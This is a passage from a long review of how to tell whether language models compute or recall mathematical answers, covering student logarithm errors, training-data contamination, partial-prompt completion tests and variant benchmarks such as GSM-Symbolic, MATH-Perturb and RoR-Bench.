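Ganesan and Dindyal report that most of the students in Weber's paper understood exponentiation as an action but not as a process. *Using variation theory to design tasks to support students' understanding of logarithms* (O'Neil and Doerr, 2015) reports a similar conclusion about both exponentiation and logarithms. Neither summary includes recalled values such as ln(1) = 0 or an error rate. Until someone checks Weber's text, Patil and colleagues' paper is therefore the only source for the claims about those two points.

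The recall claim does fit a second paper that Weber published in 2002. Weber interviewed 30 college students three weeks after they studied exponents and logarithms. Half had ordinary lessons, and the other half learned to read log_b(m) as the number of factors of b in m. Both groups could do simple calculations, but the students who had ordinary lessons could not justify the properties of logarithms. This is close to what Kenney saw, although a student who cannot justify a law may still be using it to calculate.

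As for the error rate, other studies suggest that 40% to 60% is reasonable for some tests. The rate depends heavily on the question.

| Task | Students | Wrong answers or lost marks |
|---|---|---|
| Number line (Kelecsényi and Osztényiné Krauczi) | 101 | 39% |
| Putting expressions in order (same study) | 55 | 45% |
| 16-item test (Ganesan and Dindyal) | 89 | 53% |
| Are ln(x) and log(x) equivalent? (Kenney) | 59 | 59% |
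| Solve log(x) + log(x + 9) = 1 (same study) | 59 | 63% |
| Number line without notable values (Kelecsényi and Osztényiné Krauczi) | 139 | 77% |

None of these tasks resembles the check on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which asked for the logarithms of single-digit numbers. Students would probably miss ln(7) almost every time without a calculator and hardly ever with one, so an average error rate for "logarithm problems" is a poor guide to how hard those questions should be.

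### Do models fail as students do?

Patil and colleagues refer to students both to explain why the model did well on logarithms and to argue that logarithms are hard. Both points can be right if students do well on tidy questions from memory and badly on the rest. But if the model resembles them, it should also do badly on less familiar logarithms. It got every ln problem right, but the paper does not list the inputs, so readers cannot tell how many were unfamiliar. The paper leaves a comparison with human thinking and failure patterns to future work.

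A model can resemble a student by giving the same wrong answers, by succeeding and failing on the same questions, or by doing so for the same reason. Each kind of resemblance needs its own evidence.

To test whether models make the same mistakes as students, researchers have to give both the same questions and compare their wrong answers. For example, the correct answer to log₂(4 + 4) is 3. A model that answers 4 has made the same mistake as a student who adds log₂(4) and log₂(4). A perfect score can't be used for this test because there are no mistakes to compare.

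Some agreement will also happen by chance. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, a model that picks one of them at random will match the students' most common mistake a third of the time, so 40 matches in 100 could easily be luck. Even a much higher rate might only mean that the questions contain traps like the one in log₂(3) + log₂(5). Textbooks and teaching websites also describe common mistakes, so a model could have learned a wrong answer from them just as it learned ln(e) = 1.

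A model and a class can each get half the questions right without getting the same ones right. A more useful comparison than their scores would be whether both do worse when a question adds a second logarithm or replaces familiar values with unfamiliar ones.

Most of the seven models in *Beyond Accuracy* scored near zero on factoring quadratics. Kenney describes many of the 59 students as weak in basic algebra, yet 22 used a correct method for log(x) + log(x + 9) = 1, which leads to the quadratic x² + 9x − 10 = 0. The contrast is only suggestive, since the students could use the quadratic formula and the models' low scores may partly reflect marking errors, but it doesn't support the idea that models and students find the same things hard.

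The hardest claim to establish is that a language model's errors have the same cause as students' errors. Kelecsényi and Osztényiné Krauczi explain many student errors by the order in which people learn: students spend years on ordinary algebra, then have to fit logarithms in with it. A language model's training does not follow a school syllabus, so this explanation does not carry over without further evidence. Causes are hard to identify even in students. The researchers could not find one for 18 of the 96 errors in their study, which they attribute to the lack of interviews.

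### Asking why, then changing the question

Kenney's interviews suggest that a practical way to investigate a right answer is to ask for the reason and then ask a question that needs the same knowledge in a different form. Asking for a reason exposed the confusion behind student J's correct answer. But a good reason doesn't prove computation, because a student or a model can also memorize a sentence like "e to the power 1 is e." A model's stated explanation also may not match the process that produced its answer.

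The new question should require as little extra knowledge as possible. After ln(e), good choices are log₇(7) and ln(√e), which equal 1 and 1/2. Someone who thinks of a logarithm as a power can answer both, while someone who knows only that ln and e cancel has no obvious way to answer the first. ln(5e) is less suitable because it also requires the product law and the value of ln(5), which give 2.609. A wrong answer of 5 would still be informative, because it suggests the person crossed out "ln" and "e" as if they were common factors.

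O'Neil and Doerr reversed the usual question by asking 27 students in three groups to write a logarithm equal to 3, and then another. The students produced examples in many bases and worked out how to make more, using the pattern log_b(b^x) = x. None spontaneously offered a sum such as log₁₀(10) + log₁₀(100). When O'Neil and Doerr asked the two students in the smallest group to combine their examples, the students could recall and verify the laws of logarithms but could not see why the laws were valid.

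The students may have been able to write the missing sums. O'Neil and Doerr point out that the task may have given them no reason to think of any. Similarly, Lynn knew the product law but did not think to use it.

The reversed question would also work as a test for a language model. A model asked for any logarithm equal to 3 can give log₂(8) from memory. If the question specifies base 413, the model may still recall the general pattern, but it has to calculate 413³, because log₄₁₃(70,444,997) is unlikely to appear in any textbook.

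## Finding which items memory alone could answer

A logarithm to base 413 tests calculation better than one to base 2, which is clear without running a model on either question. A whole test can be inspected in the same way. An auditor counts the possible inputs, sorts the items by what memory could supply, estimates how often the necessary facts occur in training text, and works out what a simple table or a guesser would score. The audit cannot show whether a model recalled its answers, because a model may compute an answer that it could have recalled.

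### Counting, sorting and guessing

One-digit addition has only 100 possible pairs, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. A model can memorize all the answers, so a perfect score is no evidence that it can add. By contrast, there are 9 × 10¹⁴ fifteen-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10²⁹ pairs to multiply. A training text with ten trillion of these products would cover about one pair in 10¹⁷.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems from whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Its subtraction problems have about 4 million possible inputs, few enough for a large model to store the answers if they all appeared in its training data. Its problems that add eight numbers have about 2.6 × 10²⁶ possible inputs, too many for a model to store every answer. If the test is fixed and public, though, a model needs to store only one answer per test item.

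The auditor then decides whether answering each item from memory would require a value, a rule or a whole solution. How likely the model is to have memorized it depends partly on how often it appears in print. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text, while long numbers and irrational decimals are rare.

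A test can also have millions of inputs but very few answers. One of the tasks that Srivastava and colleagues set is to decide whether one number is greater than, less than or equal to another. Ties are rare, so a program that always answers "greater" gets about half right. If the task is to count the odd numbers in a list of eight, a program that always answers 4 gets about 27% right. Guessing works far less well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest. *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for language agents, notes that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess therefore has a 0.1% chance of being right.

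### A ten-item logarithm test

The hypothetical test below accepts answers within 0.001 of the true value. With a wider tolerance, one stored value would be accepted for more inputs.

| Item | Answer | What memory could supply | Likely frequency in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ln(1) | 0 | Value | Very high |
| 2. ln(e) | 1 | Value | Very high |
| 3. log₁₀(100) | 2 | Value | Very high |
| 4. log₂(8) | 3 | Value | High |
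| 5. ln(2) | 0.693 | Value | High |
| 6. ln(10) | 2.303 | Value | High |
| 7. ln(e⁵) | 5 | Rule: ln(eⁿ) = n | High for the rule |
| 8. Solve ln(x) + ln(x − 1) = ln(6) | 3 | Whole solution | Moderate |
| 9. ln(48,213) | 10.783 | Laws and some useful values | Very low for the answer |
| 10. ln(2.91737) | 1.071 | Laws and some useful values | Very low for the answer |

There are 90,000 five-digit whole numbers like the one in item 9, and 900,000 numbers from 1 up to 10 with five decimal places, like the one in item 10. A large model could store tables of that size, so the counts don't rule out recall. A better reason to doubt recall is that hardly any text contains these particular logarithms.

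The frequencies in the table are guesses. An auditor with access to a model's training text could replace them with counts, but would have to search for each fact in several forms. For example, "ln 1 = 0", "logₑ(1) = 0" and "the natural logarithm of one is zero" all state the same fact.

A model that has memorized six values can answer items 1 to 6 and score 60%. Adding the rule ln(eⁿ) = n raises the score to 70%, and a memorized solution to item 8 raises it to 80%. A model could therefore score 80% on this test with no more calculation than copying the exponent in item 7. Always answering 3 scores 20%, because 3 is the answer to items 4 and 8.

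Only items 9 and 10 require more than memory. If a model gets both right, the 95% lower bound on its success rate with such questions is only 22%, because there are just two items. Testing whether a model can calculate logarithms would require many more items like these, with the score on them reported separately.

### Do models do better with familiar numbers?

The frequency estimates are useful only if models really do better on material they have met more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, provided early evidence that they do. They tested three models whose developers had published the training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, which allowed them to count how often each number appeared. For multiplication, they combined common numbers below 100 with the numbers from 1 to 50. They then calculated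 a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent numbers than for the least frequent. It must therefore have got at least 77.6% right for the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the least frequent, even though the least frequent had appeared millions of times in its training data. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The gap was very small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, as we would expect if the model had learned a rule that works equally well for every number.

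Part of the multiplication gap may arise because some numbers are easier to multiply. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply, and Razeghi and colleagues did not change the training text to separate the effect of frequency from that of ease.

The results also may not apply to the models people use now. GPT-J-6B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's wrong answer may be a plausible continuation rather than a failed attempt to be correct, and that findings from base models may not carry over to models with further training. The addition results support their concern. GPT-J-6B got 1.6% right with no examples and 88.2% with two, and two examples can hardly have taught it to add.

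Later researchers searched training text for links between questions and answers. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, in the same document of the Pile. They estimated how strongly the first phrase predicts the second:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

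They then compared these estimates with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it also grew with model size. For school mathematics problems from GSM8K, larger models relied less on such pairs. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems, so this result is weak evidence about how a more capable model solves them.

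The best evidence that frequency affects a model's method comes from a simpler task, comparing the sizes of two countries. Brazil is much larger than France, but France appears 211.5 million times in the training text of the open model OLMo-2 and Brazil only 67.3 million. A model that picks the more frequent name will get this comparison wrong. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models on such questions. The models first chose the more frequent name, then favored whichever name came in a particular position, and finally learned to choose the right country.

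When Chan, Huang and colleagues changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the preference for familiar names weakened and the correct method emerged sooner. Because they changed the frequencies directly, this is evidence of causation, not only correlation. But the preference never fully disappeared. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. In OLMo-2 itself, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions learned to compare areas correctly, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions did not.

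Varied training data can improve accuracy more than repetition. *Finding Memo* reports experiments that trained a small Qwen model on mathematics questions with either repeated or varied names. Accuracy rose with exposure to a name, but the largest gain, 4.8%, came when names varied in both training and testing.

### Completing a question from its opening words

Word counts do little to identify recalled solutions, because one copy of a problem and its answer in the training text may be enough for a model to reproduce the solution. If the training text is secret, an auditor can show the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest. A model that wasn't trained on the item may continue on the same topic, but it is unlikely to reproduce the exact numbers and wording.

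Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this partial-prompt test on several mathematics benchmarks. In one MATH-500 example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly as in the original, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

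The table gives the percentage of items that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US school contests) | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models completed none of the questions on the two newer tests. They should have completed some if they were simply good at predicting how mathematics questions end. Completion rates also depend on how much of each question the model is given. With 80% of each question, even Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500, presumably because little was left to guess.

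Wu and colleagues also checked whether models could answer the incomplete questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because that version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the whole questions correctly. The instruction-trained version is a fairer comparison, since it answered 43.6% of the whole questions correctly, and it answered 15.0% of the incomplete ones. Some missing endings must be easy to guess or unnecessary, but Qwen's 53.6% is still far above the instruction-trained Llama's 15.0%.

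*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that across 20 benchmarks, some base models still reproduce whole questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. A related test for multiple-choice questions hides one option and has the model supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden option much less often for newly generated questions than for questions from three existing benchmarks. They succeeded with some new questions too, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern.

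### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics, a program usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Earlier studies had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result and concluded that the training had helped Qwen recall answers it already stored.

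According to the paper, random rewards could do this because the training method limits each change in a token's probability to 20% of its old value. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which a probability can't reach, so upward pushes are never limited and tend to outweigh downward ones, making a confident answer more confident. The same would apply to an answer the model had computed confidently, so this explanation does not by itself show that Qwen recalled anything.

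Wu and colleagues also wrote a program to generate new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these when trained with correct rewards, but not reliably with random ones. This supports their explanation, although novelty was not the only difference from MATH-500. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the training gave partial credit for close answers.

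Part of the original gain came from handling the chat formatting better, not from better mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard chat formatting and 72.2% without it. Training that only helped the model cope with the formatting could raise its score by more than 20 points. A gain for Qwen on MATH-500 alone is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on uncontaminated problems and on more than one family of models.

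### Writing a new test to match the old one

If a model has memorized a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used this idea to check GSM8K scores. They paid people to write similar problems without help from language models, then had other people solve each one independently. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, chosen so that the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K, and called the result GSM1k.

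The two tests had to be equally hard for the comparison to be fair. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems, so it cannot have relied on stored solutions alone.

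Leaked questions did not fully explain the drops either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet these models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained models on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version to release.

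New contests now serve the same purpose every year. *MathArena* (2025) compares scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and finds that many models did 10% to 20% better on the older contest, or three to six of the 30 problems. Contamination is a likely reason, but contests are not matched for difficulty as carefully as GSM1k was, and an easier set of problems in 2024 would have helped every model. The same project has since released the 33 problems of the February 2026 HMMT contest, which *USA* uses as a fresh test.

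Other test writers keep their problems secret, which is useful only if the models' developers can't see them either. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems by more than seventy mathematicians, but *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes a dispute over who had seen them. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which organized the test, held back only 50 problems for independent evaluation.

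A lower score on new problems does not always mean that a model recalled the answers to older ones. Srivastava and colleagues generated new basic mathematics problems and found that Qwen2.5 models that scored over 95% on GSM8K scored below 75% on them. But some of the new problems involve lists of up to 64 numbers and are easy to understand but long to work through, so the models may have scored lower because the work was harder.

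### Leaks and facts that these checks miss

Developers usually look for leaked test items by searching for identical text. GPT-3's developers looked for matching runs of 13 words or word-like pieces, and GPT-4's for matching strings of 50 characters. Both searches can miss a paraphrase. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training text of the open model Olmo 3 for items that would teach a model to solve a test question even if the wording was different. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for about 76% of problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

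Filters can miss identical text too. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the logic test ZebraLogic in one of Olmo 3's training sets. The developers have since corrected this.

Training on paraphrased questions can also make parallel tests less reliable. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. A matched test like GSM1k could fail to reveal such a gain, because scores on the old and new questions would rise together. Scores on a different mystery-story test did not rise, though Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test.

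A search can only cover text that the auditor has. The audit program released with *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) searches public text collections, and it flagged 5 of the 500 items in MATH-500. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 word for word in the partial-prompt test. Qwen's training text is not public, so a clean search of public text is poor evidence that Qwen had not seen the questions.

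The partial-prompt test doesn't require access to the training text, but later training can hide what a model has stored. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text, while Qwen3-14B, which had further training to answer users, completed 7.4%. The second model may still recall a solution when it sees the whole question, so a low completion rate does not rule out a leak, though a high one is strong evidence of it.

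A model can learn that ln(1) = 0 without ever seeing the test, because the fact appears in many textbooks and lessons. The string "ln(1) = 0" is only nine characters long, far too short for the usual searches to catch, and removing it everywhere would mean removing much of what the model could read about logarithms. *Nothing from Something* (2026) studied whether a language model can discover zero. To be sure that their model had seen no mathematics, the researchers had to make their own version of a large web collection without any arithmetic or mathematical symbols. Unless a model's developers have done something similar, an auditor should assume that the model has stored ln(1) = 0, even if they removed every copy of the test.

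## Changing the question so that a stored answer fails

A model that has stored ln(1) = 0 may still be able to calculate other logarithms. To find out, a tester can keep the mathematics of a question the same, change whatever the model could match from memory, and compare the scores on the original and the variant. Each variant is paired with a particular original, unlike the questions in a freshly written parallel test such as GSM1k, so the tester can see which questions the model answers correctly only in their original form.

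The kinds of change block different kinds of recall.

| Change | Example | What it blocks | What memory can still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | ln(e) becomes ln(2.9) | Recalled values and final answers | Rules and solution methods |
| Renamed symbols | Letters replace the digits in 7 + 5 | Matches with familiar text | Rules, and any answer the model can translate |
| Equivalent form | ln(e) becomes ln(e) × (sin²x + cos²x) | Word-for-word matches | The original answer, which is still correct |
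| Altered condition | ln(ab) becomes ln(a + b) | Recalled solutions, including their methods | Rules that fit the new condition |
| Irrelevant information | An extra sentence about 12 pencils | Habits such as using every number | Rules, values and methods |
| Missing question | The sentence that asks for something disappears | Ordinary problem solving | The whole solution |

A missing question reverses the usual test, because a right answer is now the suspicious result.

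### New numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known variant test, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models and reported lower scores on the 5,000 variants than on the originals. They attributed the drop to the models copying reasoning steps from their training data and being unable to reason logically.

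A month later, *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used the paper to show why such claims need basic statistics. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Its analysis allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would do so by chance.

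The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so each extra digit adds 1. Number size accounted for about half of the eight significant results, and it stopped mattering when the models wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

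The main objection to variant tests is that a drop in score need not come from recall. A variant may be harder than the original, be split into unusual tokens, or look like a typing error, and any of these could lower the score of a model that recalls nothing. Researchers can address this by matching the variants to the originals for difficulty, or by measuring the extra difficulty separately.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark so that the same method still worked but the answer changed. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals and 95.0% on the variants, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 92.5% and 91.0%. Stored final answers can therefore explain at most a small part of either model's original score. GPT-4o's score fell further, from 67.0% to 62.0%.

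One older model's results illustrate recall in such a test. Of the 279 original problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set.

| MetaMath-13B | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 32.3% | 5.2% |
| Variants with the same method | 7.3% | 7.8% |

The training problems' 27-point advantage disappeared when the answers changed. Recalled solutions explain this much better than difficulty does, because if the training problems had been easier, their variants should have been easier too. o1-mini scored almost the same on the originals from the two parts, 93.9% and 94.8%.

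*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using code. The models had to work out what 684 short programs do, first with the published inputs and then with ten new inputs each. GPT-5.2's score fell 19.5 points on the new inputs, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. A strong model can therefore still depend on familiar inputs, though not all models of about the same age do.

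### New wording, same numbers

Changing the story but not the numbers also keeps the difficulty constant. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded each of 130 school competition problems in four ways, changing the names, settings and variables but keeping the numbers, steps and answer. They tested 34 models. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants, a difference equal to one problem in 130. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 96.1% to 96.4%. Some small models lost much more. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%.

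Rewording can change the mathematics by accident, as one of the paper's own examples does. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali gained 4x dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali:

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), which gives x = 5

In the variant, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of first editions to signed copies would be the same if Alice acquired 4y more first editions or if Bob gave her y signed copies. But signed copies are not first editions, so a literal reader leaves Alice's total at 16:

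(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), which gives y = 8

The answer key still lists 5, so a model that reads carefully could lose the mark, while one that recalls the dog problem would get it. Kirtane and colleagues checked the variants by hand, so this error may be rare, but a few such items could produce a drop of two or three points.

Even a perfect rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that recognizes the original problem can still answer from memory.

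### Renamed symbols

The largest drop comes from a test of addition. Yan, Lu and colleagues replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, with ten different keys. If k stands for 2, m for 3 and r for 5, then k + m should give r. The procedure for adding and carrying stays the same.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Replacement symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
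| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 7.5% as the upper limit for symbols, but three of these models did better than that. The researchers conclude that language models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule.

We would also expect a large drop if the models could add but were poor at translating. Two ten-digit numbers and their sum contain about 30 symbols. A model that translated each symbol correctly 92% of the time and never made a mistake in the addition would get about 8% (0.92³⁰) of such sums right. To separate the two skills, a tester would have to ask for translations without addition and check whether the translation errors account for the drop.

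Results from reasoning models fit the translation explanation. Developers train these models to write long workings, which give them somewhere to record their translations. Yan, Lu and colleagues had another model judge whether each solution added the digits correctly. With ordinary digits, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 73.8% of cases and a reasoning model of the same size and family in 68.9%. With symbols, the rates fell to 0.8% for Llama and 42.9% for the reasoning model.

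Training experiments by the same group are better evidence that some of what models learn is tied to notation. Extra training on ordinary sums raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on them from 83.0% to 97.2%, but the model got none of the symbolic sums right. After training on symbolic sums instead, it scored 30.7% on those and 0% on sums in ordinary digits. If it had learned only a new way of writing numbers, it would still have been able to add ordinary digits.

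Yan, Lu and colleagues also reversed the order of the two numbers. This variant is unusually well matched because B + A has the same digits and carries as A + B. Qwen2.5-7B got A + B right and B + A wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 14.9%. The researchers take such cases as evidence against a learned rule, but occasional slips could explain nearly all of them. The model got 83% of ordinary sums right, so if its mistakes on the two orders were independent, this result would occur in about 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17).

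Models also make more mistakes in logic when symbols are renamed. Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025), in *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, replaced the arrow for "implies" with a spade (♠) and asked five models for proofs. The prompt included the axioms in the new notation, so no information was missing. With only the necessary axioms, the share of Claude 3 Opus's steps that were correct fell from 86.7% to 72.0%. With all 14 axioms, it fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The study used two theorems, three attempts at each and one grader, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

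Odd-looking text can lower a score even when the mathematics and notation stay the same. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study, found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 14.7 points in reasoning mode. The drop was largest on GSM8K. A tester who introduces a symbol like ♠ should therefore include a control with equally strange text that does not affect the mathematics.

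### Added symbols and equivalent forms

Variant tests also cover university mathematics. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), an enlarged version of a benchmark first released in 2025, has 35,368 problems, all generated from 100 originals on integrals, limits, differential equations, series and hypergeometric functions. The problems contain formulas and almost no words, so a model cannot fail by misreading a story.

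For example, integration by parts gives

∫ x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) + C

where C is any constant. An added symbol, F, changes the answer but not the main method:

∫ x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³ + C

Numeric variants replace the added symbols with whole numbers of up to ten digits. Equivalent forms replace those symbols with complicated expressions equal to 1, such as sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx). The table shows percentage scores without code. SymPy is an ordinary computer algebra program.

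| System | Originals | Added symbols | New numbers | Equivalent forms | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
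| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

On the full benchmark, the three strongest models kept 82% or 83% of their original scores, while GPT-4.1 kept 62% and GPT-4o 42%. Shalyt and colleagues call this an apparent "regime shift" in robustness.

Most of the shift comes from the equivalent forms, which make up 19,330 of the problems. With added symbols, GPT-4.1 kept 82% of its original score, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 84% and more than o4-mini's 76%. So the strongest models are much better than GPT-4.1 at simplifying cluttered expressions, but relative to their original scores, they are no better at handling added symbols. A stored answer is still correct for an equivalent form, so a model that recognizes the original problem can reuse it.

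SymPy has no training text to remember, yet its score fell from 100% on the originals to 39.2% on the variants. The 100% is partly an artefact, because the researchers used computer algebra to check the originals when choosing them. But the fall shows that a system can calculate and still do far worse on these variants, so the drop in a language model's score can't all be attributed to recall.

The study has several controls for difficulty:

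- The models could simplify each complicated expression when it appeared alone, so unfamiliar identities were not the obstacle.
- Added letters lowered scores more than single-digit numbers did, although both add the same number of characters.
- Some variants simply had 1 in place of each added symbol. This made some expressions only 3% to 4% longer, but in some cases it cost a model half or even all of its score.

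The variants with added 1s are closest to the originals in difficulty, and they are the study's best evidence that weaker models depended on familiar forms.

To check whether their variants block recall, Shalyt and colleagues also put the original problem and its answer in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score by 27 points on variants with added 1s, but by only 5.1 points on variants with three-digit numbers or three added symbols. So the original answer helped little with the more heavily changed problems, and the remaining gap between the old and new scores must come mainly from something else, such as longer algebra.

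### Altered conditions

A model may recall a method and apply it to a changed problem that the method no longer fits. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested for this with RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs with images. In the original problem of one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the variant, they drive away from each other and never meet.

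Seventeen people collected the original problems, mostly from brain teasers and children's puzzles. They then changed as few words as possible to make the old method fail. They were not allowed to change only the numbers, because the researchers thought models handled that well. GPT-4o graded five attempts at each text problem.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with a note that the problem is correct |
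|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Average of all models | 72.9% | 20.9% | 25.7% |

The cars variant requires no calculation, so difficulty cannot explain a failure on it. A more serious possibility is that the models treated the change as a mistake by the writer. To test this, the researchers also added a note telling the model that the problem was correct and that it should follow the literal wording. The note helped o1 considerably but left most of the average gap. Unless the models disregarded the note, treating the change as a mistake is not the main reason they failed.

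A tendency to always give an answer could still explain part of the gap. Thirty-two of the text variants have no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized fewer than 10% of the unsolvable cases. Unsolvable problems that resemble no well-known puzzle would make a good control. If a model also gave answers to those, it would have a general tendency to answer unsolvable problems, whether or not it had recalled anything.

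Huang and colleagues also wrote altered-condition variants of their 279 MATH problems. On these, o1-mini scored 78.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 78.1% and GPT-4o 39.4%, well below their scores on the variants that kept the method. But they designed this set to require harder mathematics, so the lower scores alone are weak evidence of recall.

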